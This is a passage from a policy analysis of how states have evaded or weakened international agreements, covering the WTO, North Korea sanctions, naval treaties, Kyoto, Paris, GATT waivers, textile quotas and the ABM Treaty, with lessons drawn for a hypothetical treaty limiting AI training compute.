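Unlike both of those treaties, the World Trade Organization (WTO) had a court-like system that could rule against a powerful member. Its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), required consensus to adopt a ruling, so the losing government could block it. Joost Pauwelyn, a scholar of trade law, recalls that a series of blocked disputes in the 1980s and early 1990s almost brought the GATT system to a halt.

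When governments founded the WTO in 1995, they reversed the rule. A panel's ruling now takes effect unless a party appeals or all members, including the winner, agree to reject it. This "reverse consensus" makes adoption almost automatic, because the winner is unlikely to reject a ruling in its favor. The same default applies to appeal rulings and to permission to retaliate against a member that ignores a ruling. Governments trusted the system enough to file almost 600 disputes in its first quarter-century, according to the South Centre's *Crisis at the WTO's Appellate Body* (2019).

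Appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, the seven-member court that hears appeals, required consensus among WTO members. The United States began vetoing them in 2016 under President Obama and continued under Presidents Trump and Biden. Each appeal needs three judges. *The WTO in 2019* (Sacerdoti, Von Appen and colleagues, 2020) reports that only one remained on 11 December 2019 and that ten appeals could not proceed.

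The United States argues that the court itself was breaking the rules. Japan's economy ministry, METI, lists the US complaints, which include missed 90-day deadlines, opinions on questions a dispute did not raise, and the treatment of past rulings as binding precedents. Many other members share some of these concerns but want to fill the seats while they discuss reform. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed filling the seats for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, and the United States again refused.

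A government that loses a ruling can block it by appealing to the empty court. The ruling cannot take effect until the appeal is complete, and with no judges the appeal never ends. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". In November 2022 the European Union won a ruling against Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports, and Indonesia appealed it into the void the next month. Tsuyoshi Kawase, another trade-law scholar, counted 32 disputes on hold for this reason by the end of February 2025. The number has since grown by at least one, because in February 2026 the United States appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits to the court it keeps empty, as Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. These figures probably understate the damage, because a government that expects an appeal into the void may accept a poor settlement or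 never bring its case.

In April 2020, nineteen members announced a partial replacement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), under which they send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators while the Appellate Body cannot hear them. By the end of 2023 it had 26 participants, including the European Union and China but not the United States, according to *Appeals after the Appellate Body*.

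The MPIA works where it applies. Colombia used it to appeal a ruling on its duties on frozen fries from Europe, and other participants have settled or accepted a panel's findings, perhaps because they had given up the option of blocking them. But most WTO members have not joined, and the arrangement does not help a country in a dispute with the United States. Brazil has asked for a panel on American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods. The United States objected to the first request, but under the default rules a second request should create the panel anyway. Even if Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

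A winner in that position can still retaliate without permission, and the law firm Freshfields notes that some members have passed laws allowing them to do so. The other side may then retaliate in turn, since no final ruling establishes who broke the rules. The dispute system seems unlikely to be restored soon. Members missed their own 2024 deadline for restoring it, and a ministerial conference in March 2026 produced no meaningful result on reform, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026).

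### The expert panel on North Korea

The UN sanctions on North Korea had a similar weak point. The Security Council imposed them after the country's first nuclear test in 2006 and tightened them repeatedly, banning its arms trade and, in 2017, capping its imports of refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels a year. In 2009 the Council created a panel of up to seven experts, later eight, to investigate violations. The sanctions have no end date, but the Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year, and any permanent member could veto the renewal.

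The panel documented violations for years, including secret transfers of oil between ships at sea. The Council decided whether to act on its findings, and Russia and China grew less willing to add pressure. In May 2022 they vetoed new sanctions proposed after a series of North Korean missile tests. By early 2024 the panel was also looking into reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with ammunition for its war in Ukraine, which would have made a permanent member of the Council a party to the violation.

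On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution to renew the mandate of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted for it and China abstained. Russia had wanted the Council to put a time limit on the sanctions themselves, but the United States and its allies refused. The panel closed at the end of April. Every UN member remained legally bound by the sanctions, but the Council no longer had independent investigators to tell it who was breaking them.

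In October 2024 eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. In its first report, in May 2025, the team said that in 2024 North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles, up to nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition, and more than 11,000 troops. The team doesn't need Russian or Chinese approval to publish, and its members can share intelligence and impose their own penalties. But it has no UN mandate, and Russia and China reject its authority. The first report also came more than a year after the veto, and by then military cooperation between Russia and North Korea had grown from arms shipments to soldiers at the front.

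Under the rules of the WTO and the Security Council, no single country could block a trade ruling or lift the sanctions. But both systems relied on people whose jobs depended on a decision that one country could block. An AI agreement with automatic penalties could fail in the same way if the inspectors who trigger them needed the parties' unanimous approval to stay in office.

### Three causes of non-enforcement

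Violations can go unpunished because the parties do not agree on what happened, because no institution can act, or because no party is willing to accept the consequences of acting. These causes combine differently across the cases.

| Case | Agreed finding of fact? | Body able to act? | Party willing to bear the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | No, because Russia denied the missile's range | No, because the commission could not overrule a party | Not until late in the dispute |
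| Biological Weapons Convention | Not until Russia's admission in 1992 | No, because the Soviet Union had a veto | Only for private pressure after 1989 |
| WTO | A panel's ruling, which an appeal keeps from becoming final | Not since December 2019, except among MPIA members | Occasionally, at the risk of a trade war |
| North Korea sanctions | From the UN panel until 2024, though Russia and China disputed parts of it | No, because Russia and China have vetoes | Yes for national sanctions, but these have not stopped the violations |

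If the WTO's Appellate Body had still had enough judges to hear appeals, most of the stranded trade rulings would have become binding, as such rulings did before 2019. Its absence is therefore the main reason those violations went unpunished. An impartial inspector who confirmed the range of Russia's 9M729 missile would have made less difference. European governments might have supported Washington sooner, since NATO as a whole did not declare Russia in violation until December 2018. But Russia could still have refused to destroy the missile, and the United States would have faced the same unattractive choices.

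Facts would be harder to establish between two AI powers than they were for missiles, because a missile test is visible from space, while a forbidden training run looks from outside like any other heavy use of a data centre. In *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, Marion Messmer (2026) observes that verification becomes harder and more invasive as military technology becomes digital, and that states will probably be unwilling or unable to share their software code. She suggests limits on behaviour instead.

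The problem is worse when a violation happens quickly. American intelligence took about three years to establish that the 9M729 was a violation, but a training run can finish within months. If a breakout left little time to respond, the lack of an agreed finding could be the biggest obstacle, because the violator might gain its lead while the other side was still gathering proof.

When an agreement erodes slowly, the main obstacle to punishing violations is likely to be what governments would have to give up by acting. The United States was certain enough about the 9M729 missile to accuse Russia publicly in 2014, but it did not announce economic measures until more than three years later. After Pasechnik defected, Washington and London had a witness from inside the Soviet biological weapons programme, but they kept their protests private. In both cases governments knew enough to act but had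 other interests to protect, much as X does when it drops its complaint about Y's oversized training run to save a trade deal. Better inspection would give X more evidence, but the trade deal would be just as valuable to it.

A stronger joint commission would also help less between two AI powers than the WTO's experience suggests. The WTO could not enforce its rulings itself. They worked because a winner could retaliate with the organisation's permission and because most members wanted the system to last. A commission could authorise X to punish Y, but X would have to carry out the punishment. The commission could make this easier by approving a moderate penalty in advance, so that X did not have to choose between doing nothing and attacking Y's data centres. Other states could also help. The Netherlands and Taiwan, for example, are so important to the production of advanced chips that they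 could put pressure on either power, though the Dutch and Taiwanese governments would have reason to fear retaliation.

### What single cases can prove

A single case can refute a general claim. The 9M729 dispute shows that a government that detects a serious violation will not always punish it soon, and the WTO's experience shows that automatic rulings are not always enough to protect a legal system from one determined member. The cases also show mechanisms that a treaty's drafters might not foresee, such as the "appeal into the void", in which the losing party blocks a ruling by appealing to a body that can no longer hear cases.

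These four cases cannot show how often violations go unpunished, because they are well known for the lack of punishment. Other violations did have consequences. After an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, international inspectors found that Iran had broken its obligations. The case then went to the Security Council, where Iran, unlike Russia, had no veto. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Council imposed sanctions and how the pressure led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

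Cases are also weak evidence about what would have happened if a government had acted differently. In *Krasnoyarsk*, Michael Krepon (2019) looks for clues to the 9M729 decision in an earlier violation, an inland Soviet radar that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. American satellites found the radar in 1983. Washington protested publicly and made its removal a condition of further arms agreements, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to demolish it. This may mean that early, persistent pressure works, but the same pressure might have achieved nothing with Vladimir Putin in 2014. The radar was too big to hide, and by 1989 Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West.

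## Case histories of states that kept the letter of a treaty and defeated its aim

The United States could object to the Krasnoyarsk radar because it broke a written rule, but hollow compliance gives a rival less to object to. A party can file false or flattering declarations, or move its activity into a category the agreement doesn't limit. It can earn credit under the counting rules for changes that never happened. Or it can accept a target that requires only what it would have done anyway, which is the kind of shallow promise the enforcement school expects. A false declaration is a violation if anyone exposes it, but the rest can be legal.

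### Naval limits between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 halted a battleship race among Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. It limited each capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It also capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

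The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers a navy could build. Designers soon treated the maximum as the standard, and by the time governments met again in London in 1930, the navies of the five signatories had laid down more than forty cruisers with guns of about 8 inches.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the total cruiser tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan. It set totals for cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches (180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan) and separate totals for light cruisers, which had smaller guns. Japan then designed the Mogami class, which carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns and so counted as light cruisers. Its designers left room for 8-inch guns, which the navy installed after the treaties lapsed. The United States responded with light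 cruisers that carried fifteen 6-inch guns.

The London treaty also exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan built torpedo boats below that limit and loaded them with weapons. One of them, the top-heavy Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in March 1934, and about 100 of its crew died.

The treaties still had a benefit despite these substitutes. Cruisers were cheaper and weaker than battleships, and from 1923 to 1931 none of the five powers laid down a capital ship. The competition continued on a smaller scale, in the classes that negotiators had limited least. The SALT agreements of the 1970s left a similar gap, because they limited missile launchers while each missile came to carry several warheads.

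Some navies also lied about how much their ships displaced. The treaties provided for no inspectors, so each government reported its own figures to the others. Spies could count large warships, as Coe and Vaynman observe, but could not easily weigh them.

| Ships | Country | Declared tons | Approximate actual tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara-class cruisers | Italy | 10,000 | 11,300–11,700 |
| Mogami-class cruisers | Japan | 8,500 | At least 9,500 |
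| Battleship Littorio | Italy | 35,000 | 41,000 |
| Battleship Bismarck | Germany | 35,000 | 41,000 |
| Lexington-class carriers | United States | 33,000 | 36,000 |

Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty, but it accepted the 35,000-ton limit through agreements with Britain. The American case differs from the others because the government did not hide the extra weight. The treaty let navies add up to 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against aircraft and submarines. The United States applied this clause to two carriers it was building on unfinished battlecruiser hulls, and its official lists noted that the declared figure excluded the allowance.

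Rivals sometimes got a chance to check. In 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia docked at Gibraltar after an explosion, and the British could see that it was well over the limit. Navies were also limited in how much they could lie about a ship's size, because anyone with a good photograph could estimate the hull's dimensions. Nothing visible reveals the size of an AI training run in the same way, so a false entry in a training log could be wrong by a factor of ten rather than by a sixth.

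In the hypothetical agreement between X and Y, shifts to uncapped activities would probably matter more than lies. The cap covers only training runs, so developers would spend more on running finished models and researching better methods, even if they didn't intend to cheat. The cap could also become a target, as the 10,000-ton limit did, if each government came to see a smaller run as wasting part of its allowance. A limit on each country's total AI computing would be harder to avoid by shifting activities, but it would also restrict hospitals, banks and other ordinary users.

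### Surplus allowances under the Kyoto Protocol

Several countries could meet their obligations under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 without changing anything, whereas the naval powers at least had to change their building plans. The protocol gave developed countries allowances to emit greenhouse gases from 2008 to 2012, mostly based on their 1990 emissions, and let them trade any allowances they did not need.

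Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that every country with a target complied. Of the 36 that took part fully, only nine emitted more than their targets allowed, and those nine covered the excess with allowances or credits from elsewhere. Together the parties beat their commitment by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. An earlier analysis, Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Four key lessons for the 2015 Paris Agreement*, put the promised cut at 4% and the recorded cut at 24%. But an estimated 2.2 billion of the 2.4 billion tonnes was "hot air", meaning allowances for emissions that would not have occurred anyway, chiefly because heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed after 1990.

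Ukraine is the clearest case. Its emissions during the period averaged 42% of their 1990 level, and it ended with more than 2.5 billion spare allowances, about 57% of those it received. It got this surplus without deceiving anyone, because other governments had agreed to its target, perhaps as a concession to bring former Soviet states into the protocol.

An AI agreement could create "hot air", or surplus allowances that reflect no real cuts, if it based each party's allowance on that party's own plans. Suppose states X and Y agree to limit their chip stocks to 80% of what each expects to own in five years. Y has an incentive to inflate its forecast, and if its real plans come to only 60% of that forecast, it can comply without giving up any chips. If the agreement also allows trading, Y can sell the unused part of its allowance to X, whose developers can then legally exceed their own limit.

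Kyoto's negotiators later partly fixed the problem. For the period after 2012, Ukraine proposed a target of 76% of its 1990 emissions, far above what it was emitting. New rules agreed in Doha would have limited its allowances to its average emissions in 2008–2010. Recent measured activity is a safer basis for limits than a forecast or a peak from long ago, although a party that expects such a rule can raise its activity beforehand.

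### Credits for cuts that never happened

Under Kyoto's Joint Implementation mechanism, a country with a target could also earn credits from a project that cut emissions and sell the credits abroad. The buyer could then emit more. This leaves total emissions unchanged only if the cut is real and "additional", meaning it would not have happened without the credits.

The protocol required the host country to cancel one of its own allowances for each credit it issued, so a country that credited imaginary cuts would have to make real ones elsewhere. This safeguard worked only where allowances were scarce. About 95% of the credits came from countries with a large surplus, which could cancel allowances they would never have used.

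*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reviewed a random sample of 60 projects. It found the claim of additionality implausible for 73% of the credits and questionable for another 12%. It estimated that Joint Implementation may have made global emissions about 600 million tonnes higher than if countries had met their targets at home. The ratings are judgements based on limited public documents, but some of the projects' claims were hard to believe on any reading. The claims made by Ukrainian projects that prevented fires in coal waste heaps together implied that these projects had produced about 30% of the country's coal.

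Host governments approved 97% of the credits under their own procedures, without international review. Developers chose and paid their auditors, who faced no penalty for careless work. Publishing the documents did not ensure quality. Ukraine disclosed more than some other hosts, but most of the credits it issued were still doubtful. The size of a country's surplus affected credit quality but did not determine it. Kollmuss and colleagues rated as high in quality 97% of the credits from Germany, which expected no large surplus, and 70% of those from Poland, which expected one.

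Kyoto's carbon credits gave companies a reason to produce a polluting gas in order to destroy it. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making a refrigerant, and destroying one tonne earned as many credits as avoiding 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the mid-2011 price of €10 a credit, those credits were worth €117,000, far more than it cost to burn the gas. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* quotes Lambert Schneider as saying that such projects were "particularly vulnerable to perverse incentives".

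Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied the Russian plants that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and another potent greenhouse gas, sulphur hexafluoride. Two of the projects at first limited how much waste gas could earn credits. In June 2011 they dropped this safeguard, backdating the change to January 2010, and waste gas output jumped to unprecedented levels. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, not from higher production. A third project had no safeguard from the start and followed the same pattern. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the plants received 28–33 million credits too many, or 66–79% of those issued for the periods without safeguards.

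Output rose at each plant just when extra waste began to pay, which makes an innocent explanation unlikely. Evidence from the Clean Development Mechanism, Kyoto's similar scheme for developing countries, is more mixed. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* found that plants there also made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. But Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* describes a later study, which found that excess credits for some plants may have balanced insufficient credits for others.

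An AI agreement might reward parties for retiring chips or cancelling data centres, perhaps with permission to run more computing elsewhere. A party could then claim credit for chips it was about to scrap or for a data centre it could not have financed. If the reward were worth more than a chip costs to make, a party could manufacture chips just to retire them. The simplest protection is to limit the chips and data centres each party has, and give no credit for those it says it would otherwise have had.

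### Pledges that countries write themselves

The Paris Agreement replaced Kyoto's negotiated targets with the pledge-and-review method that Barrett and Dannenberg tested. A party must submit a new pledge every five years, and each is supposed to go further than the last. The agreement does not oblige a party to achieve its pledge, and the compliance committee cannot impose penalties. A government can therefore fulfil its legal duties by submitting an unambitious pledge on time.

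Most parties to the Paris Agreement did not even submit their latest pledges on time. The pledges, with targets for 2035, were due in February 2025, and only about a dozen parties met the deadline. The United Nations Environment Programme's annual assessment, *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), found that fewer than a third had submitted one by 30 September that year. About two thirds of countries had done so by the October 2026 edition.

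The pledges are also weak. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that global emissions would fall by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035 if countries fully carried them out. The lowest path that still brings warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 requires a 45% cut. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the commitments put the world on course for 2.6°C of warming this century.

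The gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes a year to that 1.5°C path and 6 billion to a path that stays below 2°C. According to the summary of the UNEP report in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes against the 1.5°C path that UNEP used a year earlier, which assumed that deep cuts had begun in 2020. UNEP had good reason to change its benchmark, because the old path is no longer possible and the new one accepts a period of warming above 1.5°C. But someone who compared only the headline figures might think that countries had closed more than a third of the gap, when much of the difference comes from the looser benchmark.

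The agreement may have had some effect. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and some governments may have adopted policies because of their pledges, though it is hard to know what countries would have done without the agreement. But attempts to make pledges more comparable have stalled. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, that the November 2026 climate conference reached no consensus on guidance about what pledges should contain.

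If X and Y replaced their common cap with pledges, Y could promise to keep every run below 10²⁶ FLOP while its developers planned nothing above 5 × 10²⁵. Y would then keep its pledge without changing its developers' plans, and X would have no violation to allege. The two could also repeat UNEP's change of benchmark at each review. If they measured progress against what was still achievable rather than the danger they had first agreed to avoid, they might report a shrinking gap while AI systems grew more capable.

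### Subsidy reports at the World Trade Organization

WTO members must report any subsidy that favours particular companies or industries, so that other members can judge whether it breaks the rules. A full report is due every two years. In the early 2020s, about half of the members were more than a year past the deadline and had still sent nothing.

Some of the late reporters are small, poor countries with few trade officials, and the technical help that the managerial school recommends suits them. But a shortage of officials does not explain the conduct of larger members. China joined the WTO at the end of 2001 but did not submit its first subsidy report until 2006, and it left out subsidies from provincial and local governments until 2016. A member can also report on time that it has no subsidies to declare, and the WTO has no inspectors to look for them.

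A WTO member that reports its subsidies honestly gives rivals the details they need to bring a case, even though under the rules a report is not an admission that the subsidy is illegal. A member that reports nothing faces no fine and leaves its rivals to do the research. Members can also report each other's subsidies, and in 2011 the United States listed nearly 200 Chinese programmes and 50 Indian ones. This made more information public, but it works only against governments whose subsidies leave traces in public documents.

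This problem would be worse for X and Y's register of data centres, because an honest entry could also be used to choose targets. Y might file late, or describe its sites so broadly that X learned little. The commission could let X enter its own estimate for any site that Y had failed to describe, and let that estimate stand until Y supplied evidence against it. This would give Y a reason to file promptly, but under the hypothetical agreement Y's members on the commission would have to consent to the rule.

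### Whether an AI agreement would bind only one side

Hollow compliance does the most damage when only one party practises it. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy in July, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) predict this outcome for an agreement between the United States and China. They argue that American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that companies in China did not. They say Beijing already treats trade agreements this way, and they compare the danger to Germany's breaches of the Versailles treaty and Soviet breaches of arms control agreements. They also expect China to gain from any slowdown because it is behind in frontier models and in the hardware to run them.

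Part of the historical record supports Dodge and Hochberg. Italy, Japan and Germany supplied the false figures for warships, and China's subsidy reports were late and incomplete for years. Courts, a free press and an opposition probably make it harder for a government to sustain a large secret violation. But democracies have also benefited from weak rules. The United States stretched a clause to fit its carriers, and the European Union's carbon market accepted more than 560 million Joint Implementation credits, most of them probably from Ukraine and Russia. Dodge and Hochberg also infer China's intentions from its conduct in trade and that of other states, and they offer no direct evidence that China plans to cheat on an AI agreement.

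Supporters of an AI treaty can respond by citing China's civil nuclear industry. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, and an agreement that lets the agency inspect some Chinese civil facilities took effect in 1989. In 2002 China became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to bring into force an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access. The Chinese bodies that work with the inspectors are part of the state and not independent of the Communist Party, but the arrangement has functioned for decades. On this view, an AI agreement would not need independent Chinese regulators if China had competent ones and foreign inspectors could check their work.

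China's nuclear inspections are a weaker precedent than they sound, because China chooses which facilities to offer and the arrangement places no limit on its nuclear weapons, so it would gain little by cheating. China also stopped publishing its stocks of civil plutonium after reporting the figure for the end of 2016. Its nuclear record is good evidence that Chinese institutions can host foreign inspectors, but little evidence on whether Beijing would accept inspection of something it badly wanted to build.

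During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by underreporting emissions and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A city that depended on an AI developer might shelter it in the same way, even if the national government wanted to comply with an AI agreement.

Dodge and Hochberg would not accept foreign inspection as an answer, because they regard verification of AI as nearly impossible. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. That is a strong objection to limits on how people use AI. It matters less for a cap on training computation, which applies whatever the model is for, though inspectors would still have to establish what the chips had been computing. Inspections would also be infrequent. If Y declares 60 data centres, X's 12 inspections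 a year allow it to see each one about once every five years. Between visits, X would depend on the Chinese-style domestic enforcement that Dodge and Hochberg distrust.

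## Case histories of lawful changes that weakened an agreement

Parties can weaken an agreement without changing its rules, through false declarations and evasive designs. They can also change the rules openly and legally, in at least five ways, so that the agreement restrains them less.

| Route | What it does | Who must consent | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal amendment | Rewrites the text | Usually all parties or a large majority, often with national legislatures | High, because parties publish the new text |
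| Waiver | Frees one party from a rule that still binds the others | The majority that the agreement sets | The decision is public, but later uses of it attract less notice |
| "Temporary" exemption | Takes some goods or activities out of the normal rules for a time | The parties that join it | High at first, lower at each renewal |
| Side agreement | Settles how some parties will apply the rules | Only those parties, sometimes only their officials | Often low, because it may be technical or secret |
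| Reinterpretation | Gives the old words a new meaning | All parties if it is to bind them, though one government can act on its own reading | Sometimes none until that government's conduct changes |

A government that wants relief from a rule will tend to choose the route that needs the fewest approvals. Under GATT, amending the most basic trade rules required acceptance by every member, while a waiver required only two thirds of the votes cast, provided that this majority included more than half the members. The WTO's *Article XXV Joint Action by the Contracting Parties* recounts how Cuba objected in 1955 to waivers of rules that could be amended only by unanimous vote. GATT's secretariat replied that the drafters had made the distinction deliberately. Members promised to be careful, and in 1956 they adopted guidelines calling for 30 days' notice, consultation and annual reports.

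By January 1995 the GATT's member countries had granted 115 waivers, not counting extensions, and had refused two requests. They may have been less lax than this record suggests, because some waivers only gave countries time to reorganise their tariff schedules, and governments may not have requested waivers they expected to be refused.

### The American farm waiver of 1955

The United States obtained one of the broadest waivers. Section 22 of the Agricultural Adjustment Act required the president to restrict imports that undermined federal price supports for farmers, but GATT prohibited most import quotas. In 1951 Congress decided that Section 22 would override any trade agreement. The administration then asked GATT's members to excuse the United States from the conflicting rules, and they agreed on 5 March 1955.

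The waiver had no end date or list of products. It covered whatever Section 22 required, so American law and officials determined the size of the exception. The United States said it intended to keep looking for a solution to its farm surpluses, but it refused to make this a condition. It had to consult other members, report every year and relax its restrictions when circumstances allowed.

In 1984, twenty-nine years after the waiver was granted, other GATT members were still reading the annual reports on it. According to GATT's *United States Import Restrictions on Agricultural Products* (1984), several complained that the waiver was supposed to be temporary and that American dairy surpluses had grown since 1955. One warned that a permanent waiver would weaken every country's motive to deal with its own farm problems, and another wanted a time limit. The American representative answered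 that the United States had considerably reduced its use of the waiver over the years. By 1984, the restrictions applied only to certain cotton, peanut, dairy and sugar products.

However, the United States had also just found a new use for the waiver. In June 1983 it banned imports of some sugar blends, which it said traders were using to evade its quota on ordinary sugar. Section 22 did not allow a quota below half of past imports, but if nobody had imported a product before, that minimum was zero and the president could ban it. The European Economic Community (EEC) complained. In GATT's *United States* (1990), a dispute panel found that the sugar restrictions broke the rule against quotas but fell within the waiver, although members "may not have expected" such a use in 1955. Another panel had found in 1989 that the quota on ordinary sugar, which the United States had imposed under a different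 law, was itself illegal. The waiver therefore permitted restrictions that stopped traders from evading an illegal quota.

The panel also decided that the American promise about surpluses was only a reason for the waiver and did not bind the United States. Members could treat a broken promise as grounds for withdrawing the waiver, but the panel could not withdraw it for them. SUNS (1988), a trade news service, reported that the EEC had wanted a panel to examine the waiver more widely and that the United States had blocked the request. The waiver ended after the WTO replaced the old system in 1995. The new rules, reproduced in SUNS's *Understanding in Respect of Waivers of Obligations*, ended every old waiver within two years unless members voted to extend it, and Congress stopped the use of Section 22 against WTO members.

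### A one-year exemption for cotton

The farm waiver lasted for decades, partly because it had no expiry date, but the special rules for textiles lasted even longer despite having one from the start.

American mills had complained about cheap Japanese cotton goods since the early 1950s, and in 1957 Japan began a five-year programme of export limits. Buyers turned to Hong Kong, Portugal, Egypt and other suppliers. *The History and Current Status of the Multifiber Arrangement* (Taylor, Cook and Schill, 1978) reports that American imports of cotton textiles more than doubled between 1958 and 1960, even though imports from Japan fell. President Kennedy's administration then asked the main importing and exporting countries to agree on common rules. The resulting Short-Term Arrangement ran for 12 months from October 1961. If a supplier's shipments threatened to disrupt an importing country's market,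 that country could hold them at a recent level.

The *Long-Term Arrangement regarding international trade in cotton textiles* followed in 1962. Its text, published in the Dutch treaty gazette Tractatenblad (1963), describes special measures for "the next few years". The parties recognised that these measures were unsuitable for other fields and said they did not intend to extend the arrangement beyond cotton.

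| Start | Fibres under restriction | Planned length |
|---|---|---|
| October 1961 | Cotton | 1 year |
| October 1962 | Cotton | 5 years |
| 1967 and 1970 | Cotton | 3 years each |
| 1974 (Multi-Fibre Arrangement) | Cotton, wool and man-made fibres | 4 years |
| 1978 | The same, with "reasonable departures" from the agreed terms | 4 years |
| 1982 | The same | About 4½ years |
| August 1986 | Also other vegetable fibres and silk blends | 5 years |
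| 1991 | The same | Several extensions, to the end of 1994 |
| 1995 | Gradual removal of the quotas | 10 years |

The parties widened the exemption because exporters had adapted to it by shifting to man-made fibres, which the cotton rules did not restrict. During the 1960s, American imports of man-made-fibre textiles rose more than tenfold, while cotton imports roughly doubled. The importing countries saw adding polyester as closing a loophole, but it also moved more trade outside GATT's ordinary rules.

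The same thing happened in 1986, when China, South Korea and others were selling clothes made of ramie, a plant fibre. The British government told Parliament that the new fibres were included because of problems "experienced particularly by the United States" (Hansard, 1986). India signed under protest (Raghavan, 1986, *MFA Exporters Voice Concern over U.S., Canadian Actions*). The protocol that added the fibres also affirms that the "final objective" is to apply GATT's normal rules to textiles (Official Journal, 1986, *Protocol extending the Arrangement regarding international trade in textiles*). The case for delaying those rules was weak by then, because GATT's own secretariat had concluded two years earlier that nothing special about the textile trade warranted special arrangements (Raghavan, 1984, *Nothing "Special" About Textiles and Clothing Trade, Says GATT*).

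A study for the Commonwealth Secretariat observed that poorer exporting countries kept signing partly because they feared the alternatives. The arrangement at least guaranteed them some growth, whereas an importing government acting alone might have imposed harsher quotas. At each renewal, their realistic alternative to the exemption was therefore something worse, not a return to the normal rules. An expiry date protects the weaker party only if that party can expect the original rule to return then.

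The quotas also came to benefit some exporters. The United States had export-restraint agreements with one country in 1962, 30 in 1972 and 40 in 1994 (MacDonald 2006, *The World Bids Farewell to the Multifiber Arrangement*). By the end, the quotas protected Taiwan's trouser makers, who no longer filled their own quota, from Indian competitors who nearly filled theirs.

The system's quotas were to be removed on a fixed schedule, in stages in 1995, 1998, 2002 and 2005. Hudson, Ethridge and Mutuc (2011) point out in *Lessons Learned from the Phase-out of the MFA* that importing countries left the most sensitive products until last. The delayed adjustment came all at once when the last quotas ended in January 2005, more than 43 years after the one-year arrangement began. American imports of cotton trousers from China rose by 1,094% in the first nine months, and by the end of the year the United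 States and the EU had each negotiated new limits with China.

### The broad reading of the ABM Treaty

Other governments had to agree to both trade exceptions, but in October 1985 the United States announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty without asking the Soviet Union. The treaty barred both countries from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was a research programme on such defences, including lasers in orbit.

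On 6 October Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said in a television interview that the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems using new technology. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supplied the legal argument. A statement attached to the treaty provided that if either side created defences based on "other physical principles", the two would discuss how to limit them. Sofaer inferred that the main ban covered only the technology of 1972, so the parties could test newer systems as long as they did not deploy them. His critics replied that the statement concerned only fixed, land-based defences, the one kind the treaty permitted, and that the ban on space-based systems covered every technology.

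Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, complained that the new reading would gut the treaty. The Soviet Union called the planned programme a violation, and many European allies objected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. Secretary of State George Shultz retreated within days, saying that the broad reading was fully justified but that the United States would keep to the narrow one in practice. This barely constrained the administration at first. An internal paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian advised that the narrow reading allowed the whole $26 billion, five-year research programme. It also recommended protecting the American case against the Krasnoyarsk radar, which a loose approach to the treaty's wording might have weakened.

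Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, reviewed the record of the Senate's 1972 debate and concluded that senators had approved the narrow reading. An article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) explained that if presidents could reinterpret treaties at will, they could tell the Senate whatever it wanted to hear before a vote and choose another meaning later. Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the narrow reading. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it added a condition requiring the president to interpret the treaty as the two branches had understood it at the time.

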